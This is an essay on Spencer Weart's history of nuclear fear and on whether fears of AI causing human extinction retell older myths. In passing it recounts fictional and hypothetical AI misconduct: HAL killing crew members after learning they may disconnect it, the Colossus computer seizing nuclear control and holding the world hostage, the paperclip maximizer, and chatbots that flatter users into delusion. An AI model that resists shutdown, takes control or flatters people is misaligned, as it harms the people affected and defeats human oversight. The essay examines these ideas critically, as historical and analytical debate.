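# Spencer Weart's history of nuclear fear and the argument over AI doom

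## What Weart found in the history of nuclear images

Spencer Weart, an American physicist turned historian, calls the dread that people attach to everything nuclear, bombs and power stations alike, "nuclear fear". He traces much of it to stories older than nuclear physics, about alchemists, deadly rays, and a world that burns and rises again. He argues that scientists, journalists and film-makers fitted atomic energy into those stories decades before anyone could build a bomb or a reactor, and that the stories kept shaping opinion after the real devices arrived. His thesis is about nuclear history, but people now make an argument of the same form in disputes over whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity.

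Weart earned a doctorate in physics and astrophysics in 1968, retrained as a historian of science, and directed the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics from 1974 to 2009. His 552-page *Nuclear Fear: A History of Images* (1988) traced nuclear symbolism around the world. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (Weart, 2012) covered the same history in 367 pages and extended it to the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011. Weart told Matthews (2012), in *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, that he wanted a book for every reader, and that psychologists and neuroscientists had meanwhile learned more about how anxieties arise and spread. The historian Michael Gordin (2012), in a Physics Today review also titled *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, wrote that the cuts mostly removed material about the world outside the United States.

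Weart uses "image" to mean a picture or concept that carries several meanings at once, such as the mushroom cloud, the white cooling tower or Godzilla. These images come in clusters, and each one calls up others in its cluster. A mention of radiation, for example, brings to mind the mad scientist and the ruined city. Weart ranks the nuclear cluster, or image complex, among the most powerful that people have made outside religion.

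### The new alchemists

In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working together in Montreal, discovered that radioactivity is a sign that an atom is changing from one element into another. Weart recounts what followed in *Images of nuclear energy*, a 1991 article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soddy blurted out that this was transmutation. Rutherford told him to call it something else, warning, "They'll have our heads off as alchemists." The press compared their work to alchemy anyway, and Rutherford eventually did too.

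In Weart's reading, transmutation means a passage through ruin to something better, and gold is the lesser part of its meaning. Alchemists believed that substances in the crucible died, rotted and came back in a purer form. They took this process as a guide to spiritual change, in which a person goes down into darkness and comes out transformed. Many cultures extend the pattern to whole societies, with a Golden Age following a time of plague and war or, at the extreme, the destruction of the universe. When physicists announced that they had found transmutation, the news therefore brought up hopes of perfect health and endless plenty as well as thoughts of the end of the world.

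The idea that atomic energy could end the world appeared almost at once. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) records that in 1903 Soddy described the Earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly only awaiting a suitable detonator to make it "revert to chaos". The same year, Rutherford remarked playfully to a colleague that a wave of atomic disintegration might run through all matter and turn the globe into helium. The colleague printed the remark, calling it a "nightmare dream of the scientific imagination", and Rutherford's name became attached to the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" could blow up the universe unawares. People had always imagined the end of the world, but Weart finds it relatively new to imagine a single experimenter causing it, rather than God or a cosmic catastrophe.

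This chronology is Weart's best evidence. He noticed that mid-century cartoons of the planet as a bomb on a fuse matched pictures he knew from the turn of the century, long before the discovery of fission, and he concluded that such pictures could not have come from any realistic appraisal of nuclear energy. That seems right for the exploding planet, but less clearly so for the idea that atoms hold great energy. Badash and colleagues also describe how Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings, and how Rutherford, in a 1904 textbook, correctly reasoned from the heat given off that atoms hold "an enormous store of latent energy". Physicists could estimate this energy but had no way to release it, and the old stories filled that gap. Soddy himself pointed out that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not set off the next.

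Many physicists doubted the dramatic claims about atomic energy. Rutherford assured a worried friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston raised the possibility of all the water on Earth detonating and turning the planet into a new star, but judged it too remote to take seriously. By 1933 Rutherford was calling talk of using atomic energy with the means then available "moonshine".

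Before the Second World War most people encountered radioactivity as medicine. Soddy had made this link too, writing that the philosopher's stone was also supposed to be the elixir of life. Radium did help against certain cancers, but newspapers went on to suggest that it might cure tuberculosis, make the blind see and raise the dead. By 1930, according to Weart, druggists could sell about a hundred patent medicines with radium as the active ingredient, for complaints from warts to baldness. The same newspapers correctly reported that the rays could cause sterility, mutations and cancer. In Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, David Ropeik, a writer on risk, cites Weart's count of American magazine headlines about radiation between 1900 and 1940, in which three quarters were neutral or split evenly between good news and bad. Weart still describes the mood as generally positive,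 with the anxiety mostly confined to science fiction and B-movies.

In those films radiation was a ray, and rays had a long history as bearers of magic power, from the thunderbolt to the evil eye. In *The Invisible Ray* (1936), Boris Karloff played a scientist whose radium projector could heal people or blast them. He meant to use it for good, but he received a dose himself, began to glow in the dark and killed people with a touch. In *Death Rays*, a lecture for a National Academy of Sciences panel on reactors, Weart showed this character's ancestry in successive slides of an alchemist, Faust the sorcerer and the mad scientist. He also showed a line from *The Doomsday Men* (1938) in which the speaker promises to peel the skin off the Earth like an orange.

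H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* has the entire pattern. Wells dedicated it to Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that it owed "long passages" to that book's eleventh chapter. Scientific American's May 1914 notice, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), made the same connection and explained that radioactive substances give off energy as they decay, so the results would be tremendous if the decay could happen explosively fast. In the novel's first chapter, *The New Source of Energy*, a scientist called Holsten learns to tap the atom in 1933, the year of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. War follows, and atomic bombs leave cities uninhabitable for generations. The survivors then see that they need a world government, run by scientists and the scientifically minded. Soon there are atom-powered cars, cities in the deserts and the Arctic, universal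 peace and free love. Soddy had likewise promised that people who could transmute matter would make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden".

This line of descent can be explained without a theory of the unconscious, because Soddy had studied the history of alchemy and used it deliberately, and Wells had read Soddy. Elsewhere Weart relies more on psychology, and reviewers have been uneasy about it. In its review of *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Publishers Weekly complained that he "dabbles in psychology" and referred to symbols that "supposedly pervade" the public's thinking. The doubt is fair when applied to ordinary readers, since the chain of borrowing shows where the plot came from but not how much of the alchemy a cinema audience in 1936 took in.

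### From Hiroshima to the test ban

On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, a radio broadcaster told listeners, "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein." Weart finds talk of doomsday, hellfire and cosmic secrets throughout the first coverage, before any accurate report of what had happened in the city. This is some of his strongest evidence, because people who did not yet have the facts could only draw on ideas they already had. The bombing also made the stories more credible. Doomsday was now "as real a part of the possible future as tomorrow's breakfast", Weart writes in a passage from his 2012 book quoted by the North Coast Journal.

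Scientists added to the alarm on purpose, hoping that fear would push people to prevent another war. A lobbying group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the bomb, mailed 42 mayors lumps of sand melted by the first test explosion, so that they could picture what might happen to their own cities. Speakers and writers liked to describe a crossroads, with atomic destruction down one road and an atomic Golden Age down the other. Alchemy had long paired destruction with a golden age, and the crossroads presented them as a choice.

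Weart thinks that public views just after Hiroshima were much the same as before it, hopeful on the surface with a strong undercurrent of anxiety. Ropeik's retelling instead makes 1945 the turning point. Governments worked to sustain the hope. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to promote civilian nuclear technology around the world, which Weart regards as in large part a propaganda campaign against nuclear fear. The administration also commissioned a Disney film, *Our Friend the Atom*. Ford promised atomic cars. In a 1956 national survey, three quarters of Americans supported nuclear power.

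In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and fallout, the radioactive dust thrown up by the explosion, came down on a Japanese fishing boat called the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died. In Pethokoukis's interview, *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart on the history of nuclear energy*, Weart gives two reasons why the hydrogen bomb changed so much. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb, so a suburban schoolchild who might once have gained some protection by hiding under a desk would now be inside the fireball. Its fallout also could not be hidden or kept at a distance. Gordin calls fallout the central node in Weart's web of images, which makes sense because the dust was invisible, poisonous and potentially everywhere, and people had no defence against it. Until then people had seen radiation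 as a mixture of good and bad magic, but many now saw it as simply evil. The film *Them!*, also from 1954, showed giant ants emerging from a New Mexico test site.

The protests that followed targeted bomb tests. Weart describes fallout as a "stalking-horse" for nuclear war. Protesters mainly wanted not to be bombed, but radioactive dust in milk affected them at home, and a halt to testing looked like a first step towards slowing the arms race. Focusing on fallout made the campaign effective but fragile. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which Weart considers the all-time peak of nuclear fear, the American and Soviet leaders agreed to move their tests underground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 removed the fallout, but the arms race continued.

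*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) independently supports Weart's account of the decline in concern that followed. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem; by 1965, only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Meanwhile, the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. Boyer allows that the calm had "a certain rational basis", because relations with the Soviet Union had improved and war looked less likely, regardless of the number of warheads.

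### How the fear reached the reactors

Weart suggests that the next step may be explained by displacement, the shift of a fear from something too hard to face onto something easier to oppose. People could do nothing about the missiles and stopped thinking about them. Then the power companies began building reactors. Weart told Pethokoukis that if you are locked in a room with someone holding a flamethrower and somebody lights a match, you are going to get upset.

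Part of Weart's account is more ordinary and would hold even if his psychological claims were wrong. Many of the organisations and individuals who had fought bomb tests went on to fight reactors, and they used the same argument about radiation. Fallout thousands of miles from a test gives each person only a tiny dose. If one unit of radiation kills whoever receives it, the question is whether a millionth of a unit given to each of a million people would kill one of them. Scientists who opposed testing argued that very low doses spread over millions of people do harm. Weart doubts this but grants that the science remains uncertain. Once people had accepted the argument for fallout, it applied equally to radiation released by power stations.

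The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted American nuclear power and regulated its safety, also made enemies by being secretive and treating public worries as hysteria. In a line that Ropeik quotes from the book, it kept "converting modest skeptics into embittered enemies". By the mid-1970s many opponents said openly that reactors stood for the whole system of centralised military, industrial and bureaucratic power. Weart adds, less flatteringly, that the symbol-makers were journalists, professors, campaigners and film stars, whose own influence grows as that of industrial managers shrinks. That may be so, but it would give them an interest in spreading true criticism of industry as well as false.

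Boyer's evidence suggests that in the 1960s reactors eased people's fear of the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Commission, toured the country describing cheap power and medical wonders, and in 1967 President Johnson gave a speech titled "Nuclear Power: Key to a Golden Age of Mankind". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter observed that year that hopes for civilian energy had been an "emotional counterweight" to nuclear destruction. Weart says dread shifted to civilian radioactivity around 1970, so the two historians do not contradict each other. But for some years after the treaty, the old hopeful images of reactors were evidently stronger than the fearful ones, so something besides leftover fear must have made the fearful ones prevail.

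Opposition to nuclear power was already strong when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had its accident in 1979, thirteen days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a threatened meltdown. A worse accident followed in 1986 at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Weart dates a decline in nuclear fear from that year in a 2010 essay, "Nuclear fear 1987–2007: Has anything changed? Has everything changed?", which Crease summarises in *Nuclear fear revisited*. Polls, surveys and media analyses all showed the fear falling after two events of 1986. One was the Reykjavik summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, after which the Cold War eased. Weart told Crease that it was natural for the fear of reactors to diminish, since much of it was "displaced fear of nuclear war". The other event was Chernobyl, in what Weart calls "a seeming paradox". The accidents put an end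 to the utopian promises, made engineers more cautious and cut the number of new reactors starting up, so protesters had less to protest against.

These claims are somewhat hard to reconcile. After 1963 fear of reactors grew while open fear of war shrank, but after 1986 both declined. Displacement can explain both periods only if fear of war stayed strong but mostly unvoiced through the 1960s and 1970s, then actually lessened once the Cold War wound down. Weart believes this, and there is a little evidence for it. When the power failed across the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. But unvoiced fear is hard to measure. Boyer objected to a similar idea, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's "psychic numbing", on the grounds that a single psychological formula does not explain why concern rises in one decade and falls in another. The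 same objection applies to displacement. And because the Cold War thawed and the nuclear industry stalled at the same time, the decline after 1986 cannot show which of them caused it.

The images did not go away. In his essay, Weart identifies nuclear terrorism as their new outlet, and he notes that when the Bush administration wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003, imagined nuclear weapons moved the public more than biological or chemical ones. In 2012, after what he saw as panicky responses to Fukushima, he told Matthews that the fears had gone "underground" and that people's perceptions had not really changed beneath the jokes in *The Simpsons*. A campaign in Taiwan suggests how durable the associations are. In 1989, the atomic energy authorities there spent heavily to reassure the public about a new reactor, but any effect that surveys detected was an increase in worry.

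### Gordin's objection

Gordin admires the book and thinks future histories will have to put its arguments at their centre, but he objects that Weart treats the link between reactors and bombs as purely symbolic when much of it is physical. Reactors produce the plutonium for warheads, and the uranium for reactors and bombs comes from the same mines. Early nuclear engines drove submarines whose main task was to carry nuclear missiles. The agencies that promoted civilian reactors, first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, also manufactured weapons. Boyer had written much the same in 1984, describing atomic energy as a single world with deeply intertwined parts.

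Weart can answer some of this. The images of rays, ruined cities and reckless experimenters were all in place by 1914, before anyone had plutonium or a reactor, so the material links cannot have produced them. He also takes those links into account. The 1991 article sets out four levels of explanation: the technical realities of reactors and radiation, the political meaning that nuclear energy took on, the old myths, and, underlying the rest, the threat of nuclear war. He also told Pethokoukis that reactors bring secrecy with them "because nuclear weapons are involved", which is the same kind of connection that Gordin makes.

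The objection still holds for the years after 1945. If the same agency makes the warheads and promotes the power stations, and a reactor can supply the material for a bomb, a citizen who connects the two is drawing an inference, quite possibly a sound one, rather than displacing a fear. Weart's images are more useful for explaining what these material links do not explain, such as why radioactive waste causes deeper anxiety than any other industrial waste. He thinks the myths are largely why nuclear energy, of all technologies, became the symbol of modern industrial society. That is a judgement, and the four levels come with no way of measuring how much of the fear belongs to each.

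Weart has a stake in this judgement because he wants more reactors. He told Matthews that his main reason for concern about nuclear fear is that it holds back a relatively carbon-free source of energy "which we desperately need", and he believes that the retreat to coal has cost many lives. An advocate of reactors has a motive for treating opponents' fears as symbolic. However, Ropeik noticed that the 2012 book hardly mentions the long-running study of atomic bomb survivors, whose surprisingly low cancer figures would have helped its case. Weart also recommends measures that the industry would be unlikely to ask for, including extremely scrupulous regulation, the closure of antiquated reactors if need be, and money for people who live near waste sites to hire their own experts. Pasachoff, in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, quotes advice from the book's closing note: "The best way to affect imagery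 is to alter reality." Weart thinks much of the anxiety comes from distrust of the authorities, who can overcome it only by becoming more trustworthy. This explains fear by how institutions behaved, which is close to the history that Gordin asked for.

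## The case that AI doom repeats an old story

Weart seems never to have applied his thesis to artificial intelligence. *The Physicist as Mad Scientist* (Weart, 1988) comes nearest. It opens with a Saturday-morning cartoon in which a crazed scientist tries to enslave the human race with a deadly "atomic robot", but its subject is the reputation of physicists. In 2012 Weart told Matthews that Godzilla recalls the mad scientist's monster and the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, "and so back to bombs".

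Writers on AI seldom mention Weart either, although they often turn to nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear past for governing AI. They cover the first attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international bodies and domestic safety rules. None is about the history of images, and Weart does not come up. At least one essayist has brought him into the AI debate, but did not conclude that the danger is imaginary. Those who argue that AI doom (the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity) is an old story reached that view in other ways, some by studying religion and fiction and others by looking at the many predicted disasters that never happened.

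The doom claims they criticize became much more prominent in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that such figures were familiar, since the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had estimated 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk up to 20 per cent.

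### The creature and its maker

Stories in which a creation turns on its maker are much older than the computer. A column in the Taipei Times (2023) starts with the golem, which served people in most folk tales but became disobedient and destructive in versions told in early nineteenth-century Prague. The column suggests that this golem probably influenced Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), though a shared plot is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Shelley's creature learns to speak and read poetry, finds that people see him only as a monster, and turns on the man who made him. Isaac Asimov later mocked the fear that our artificial doubles will replace or destroy us, calling it the "Frankenstein complex".

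The idea that machines might replace humanity is also old. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper letter that machines were evolving and would succeed humanity. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace 150 years of speculation about machines that reproduce and evolve, and complain that people now debating the subject rarely look back beyond the 1940s. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and ended with manufactured workers wiping out humanity. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) quotes a character in the play who reports that the robots are "already aware of their superiority" and hate everything human.

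Two films retold the plot with computers. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) combines the rebellious machine with nuclear weapons. The United States gives a computer control of its missiles so that no human can start a war by mistake, and the computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and holds the world hostage. It then promises to end famine and disease under its rule. H. G. Wells had used much the same sequence in *The World Set Free*, where good management follows nuclear terror.

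PopMatters' *Today's AI Sublime Was Forged in Cold War Cinema's Atomic Monsters* makes an argument much like Weart's but doesn't name him. It treats the atomic films of the 1950s as a "rehearsal" for AI, with the same runaway experts and invisible threats, and it sees Hammer's Baron Frankenstein and the rocket scientist Quatermass in today's laboratories. It also acknowledges that those films contain nothing like a chatbot that flatters a user into delusion, because governments built the bombs, whereas private companies build chatbots to please customers. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026), an essay on doomsday films for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise describes how film-makers added AI and other newer dangers to the threat of nuclear war.

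A sceptic can reason from this material as Weart did from early cartoons of the Earth as a bomb. People pictured the murderous machine before any machine could have suggested it, so the picture did not come from studying machines. That is a fair conclusion about the picture, but it covers less of the modern argument, in which the machine need not resent anyone or revolt like Čapek's robot slaves. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips follows its instructions until it has used up the Earth, people included, because nobody gave it a reason to stop.

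### Paradise after the upheaval

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the other half of the old pattern in the hopes of AI's enthusiasts. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, which present them with the authority of science.

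Geraci (2010) details the parallel in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, drawing mainly on texts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They see the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, as the source of alienation. They believe technological evolution will rescue us at the "Singularity", when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes ours and people can copy their minds into machines. The copied minds will live for ever in a virtual world, recreate the dead by simulation and gradually turn the universe into one enormous thinking computer. Moravec and Kurzweil consider this process inevitable, much as the ancient writers did God's plan.

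This is close to what Weart means by transmutation, but Geraci is describing promises. Moravec expected little trouble from the machines, since "antisocial software would sell poorly". Geraci also declines to say whether the predictions are true. He wants the religious element acknowledged because it shapes funding and public acceptance, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

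He uses Japan to show that the story need not take its Western form. Shinto finds spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as in rocks and rivers, and priests sometimes held rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The career of the biologist Makoto Nishimura, whom both Harper and Geraci discuss, shows how the same story could develop differently in Japan. According to Harper, *R.U.R.* so alarmed Nishimura when it opened in Tokyo in 1923 that he set out to build benevolent robots as a safeguard. Geraci writes that the golden automaton Nishimura completed in 1928 looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

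Ruby Thelot applies the religious comparison to the warnings as well as the promises. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, builds on Geraci and sets out six steps found in most millenarian stories, in which a cataclysm brings in a perfect age. People feel that their world is soiled, a prophecy warns them of what is coming, tribulation follows, a crisis threatens humanity's survival, a higher power rescues them, and utopia begins. In the AI version, the mortal body is what is soiled, and the prophecy says that AI will free us from it. The tribulation is lost jobs and social upheaval. The crisis is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, with values unlike ours. The researcher who solves alignment is the saviour, and the utopia is a digital life of abundance. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less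 for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

The fit depends on combining the beliefs of two groups. Contempt for the body and hope for a digital heaven come from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat of extinction comes from their critics, and few people hold all six beliefs in that sequence. In the religious stories, the cataclysm must also happen before paradise can arrive. People who warn about AI usually present catastrophe and abundance as alternatives, which is closer to the crossroads of 1945 than to the Book of Revelation. Thelot's template also includes a step called "existential risk", a modern term from the debate it is supposed to explain. The essay is more persuasive about the promises, in its questions about who could afford the technological heaven and who would be left outside.

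Other evidence also suggests that AI stories run to extremes. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes seventy years of grand claims about an imminent revolution, "often with an apocalyptic undertone". *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that Cave and colleagues saw a "tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes" in Western accounts of AI. They also found that most of eight common storylines worried British respondents more than they excited them. But the paper also cites an analysis that found New York Times coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

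### A record of false alarms

A prediction that resembles an old plot may still come true. The other argument addresses the prediction more directly, by looking at how earlier ones turned out. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on society and industry, gave the most systematic version in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. Without naming Weart, he describes how predictions of technological doom spread and finds that they follow much the same course each time.

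The story starts with intellectuals who describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Landau-Taylor thinks they usually reason well. Enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. The public takes no notice yet. Then some of the intellectuals vividly describe the end coming within a decade or two. Their arguments become looser, although the careful ones label their assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world followed what she admitted was a "relatively unrealistic path", because it was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, needed a note added to explain that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032.

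Activists, journalists and novelists then spread the picture to the public without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse. Nobody announces that it is no longer expected, but people "simply wander away from the subject", as they did from the famines predicted for the 1970s.

Landau-Taylor argues that believers in AI doom go wrong when they move from saying superhuman machines are possible in principle to saying they will arrive soon. Storytellers have said since *R.U.R.* that such machines would be dangerous. In his view, the believers add intellectual authority to the claim that the machines are near, but he thinks elaborate models and surveys of researchers cannot support that claim.

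This is a better argument than the one from images because it challenges a premise central to the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The study covers only the reasons that speakers gave, so inherited images might still be influencing them. But anyone who thinks so needs to show which judgments the images affect, and guesses about the speed of progress are a likely candidate.

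The events of September 2026 partly fit Landau-Taylor's sequence. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, judged some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative, and complained that the media too rarely separate the two. Hubinger's estimate fits less well because he works on the problem and stated a probability himself, so no populariser had removed his uncertainty.

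The last stage is the hardest to check. By Landau-Taylor's account, fear that fallout would poison the whole planet lasted "a decade or two". The theory of nuclear winter followed in the 1980s, and held that soot from burning cities would block the sun and starve billions. He treats this as a new justification for the old fear, so the timeline can restart whenever someone proposes a new mechanism. He dates wide public alarm about AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. On his schedule, people would lose interest between 2042 and 2052, so it is too early to tell whether AI fits the pattern.

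His list of failures is also open to dispute. He includes industrial pollution, but says that wealthy countries mandated scrubbers, cleaner landfills and other remedies in the 1970s. He also includes global warming, which he expects to do far less harm than people commonly imagine. Weart, who has studied inherited dread closely, disagrees about how dangerous warming is. He told Matthews that it is "our great long-term problem" and that he feared a novelist was right to assume a century of ecological catastrophe.

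Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. He asks only that readers insist on an argument with every step filled in.

The political scientist John Mueller has less patience. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists eminent people who were sure of disaster. After 1945 the historian Arnold Toynbee saw no sign that the run of ever fiercer wars had peaked with the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller also quotes the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller ties the warning to poison gas, but the longer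 passage in Landau-Taylor's essay shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft.

Mueller thinks today's alarmists are shrewder than Morgenthau, because if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance can say they were "90 percent right". This is a real weakness in such forecasts, since a decade of survival would barely count against them, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong. Mueller also endorses a New York Times editorial which held that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". That claim fits poorly with an essay against alarm, because people seldom decide to restrain something until someone has raised an alarm about it.

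In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the whole series to nuclear war, which he calls the "progenitor of today's imaginary catastrophes". He argues that the bomb broke the belief that science improves human life, and that audiences then learned from films such as *Godzilla* and *Dr. Strangelove* that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk. His other causes include lost faith in democratic government and companies that have learned to profit from frightening stories. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further on that last point and calls AI extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". If Ball is right, current commercial motives explain more of the alarm than ancient anxieties do.

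Lewis comes closest to Weart in subject, and Ropeik drew a similar lesson from Weart's book, that nuclear fear gave rise to modern distrust of technology and science. But Lewis thinks the bomb created the template for later fears, while Weart finds it already in place before the bomb. Lewis also concedes that nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat", so by his own account the first of these fears was justified. And one of the warnings he treats as a false alarm was more accurate than he suggests. He contrasts a 2019 warning of a pandemic that would kill tens of millions with seven million deaths from Covid-19 in three years, but the World Health Organization has estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

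*Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, agrees that fears of AI are modeled on nuclear war but still treats AI as dangerous. It objects that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear strike reuses a simple picture from the early Cold War, and proposes the slow, uncertain disruption of a nuclear winter as a better comparison. Landau-Taylor would presumably say that both comparisons rely on failed prophecies.

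Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, goes back to the 1920s, another decade that followed a pandemic and a great war. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day blast a township. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them from annihilation. The detective novelist R. Austin Freeman warned in 1921 that reliance on machines was degrading the species. Harper calls such episodes "elite panics", which prominent people create and spread when social change threatens their position.

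Harper's history gives limited support to anyone who wants to dismiss the danger of AI, because he recognises that some of these prophets were partly right. Churchill's orange-sized bomb was a fair guess at the atomic bomb, which came twenty-one years later. Harper says that the Cold War panics rested on "all-too-real threats" and that echoes of the 1920s do not make today's fears baseless. He objects mainly to fatalism, the belief that people are too selfish and violent to save themselves. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's essay, and Harper wants well-funded public programmes and international cooperation on AI in the same spirit.

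### When technological doom became popular

Landau-Taylor and Weart disagree about when the fear of technology ending civilisation began. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War. In the 1860s educated people worried that the coal would run out, but they made almost no impression on the public. After 1918 the fear was suddenly everywhere, and statesmen responded with the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Weart describes physicists talking in 1903 about blowing up the planet, and a 1914 novel that depicts an atomic war.

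Most of the conflict between Weart and Landau-Taylor disappears if a "popular" fear is one that ordinary people feel and politicians have to answer, because Landau-Taylor is dating that fear, while Weart is dating the images. Weart does not claim that the early images caused that kind of fear. He thinks the radium years were generally hopeful and, as Gordin notes, dates the dramatic escalation of nuclear fear to 1954.

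The word does less to support Landau-Taylor's starting date if it means "widely read". In *Icarus armed with vipers over Iraq*, Engelhardt recalls that London had already burned down more than once in popular fiction by the late nineteenth century, and that writers imagined air wars that wiped out whole nations. Landau-Taylor doesn't mention these books, though he uses a novel, Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), as evidence of the mood between the wars. If fiction from 1930 counts as evidence, fiction from 1890 should too, which makes his starting date look too late.

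Both men can be right if the stories came first and later events, the trenches in one case and fallout in the other, made them frightening. That weakens the argument from images for AI. Plays and films had shown robots exterminating people for a century by the time ChatGPT appeared, but by Landau-Taylor's account the fear became widespread only when the public encountered a machine that could hold a conversation.

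## The case that an old image can fit a real danger

Atomic bombs appeared in fiction more than thirty years before anyone dropped a real one. *Strange even to the men who used them* (Wellerstein, 2026) traces the idea to Wells's *The World Set Free*, although Weart told Pethokoukis of a 1901 novel in which a terrorist carries an atomic device. Wells's bomb is a black sphere two feet across. An airman bites a stud on it to let the air in, then throws it from his plane. It keeps exploding where it lands, losing half its power every seventeen days.

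No real weapon behaves like that, but Wells was right that an aircraft could carry enough atomic energy to wreck a city, and that the weapon would leave radioactivity behind. Both predictions came true in August 1945. However, no world government of scientists followed, and the planet, which Soddy compared to a store of explosives, has not exploded.

The same stock of stories had therefore produced one true forecast and several false ones, and nobody could have picked out the true one by tracing where they all came from. To call a belief false because of its origin, without looking at the evidence for it, is the genetic fallacy. The evidence that set the bomb apart from the exploding planet came from physics. Soddy wrote in his 1909 book that the fourteen ounces of uranium in a small bottle held as much energy as about nine hundred tons of coal. As Wellerstein points out, the book contains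 no warning about weapons, and the jump from fuel to bomb seems to have been Wells's own. The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he saw at once that it might make a bomb, so the old image helped him notice a real danger early.

Among those who call AI doom an old story, Thelot comes closest to the fallacy, by treating the warnings mainly as an expression of ancient anxieties. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, avoids it by arguing from failed predictions. The origin of a fear does affect how much the fear counts as evidence. If people would dread thinking machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, widespread dread is poor evidence of danger. That is a reason to discount opinion polls, but it doesn't change the strength of the technical arguments.

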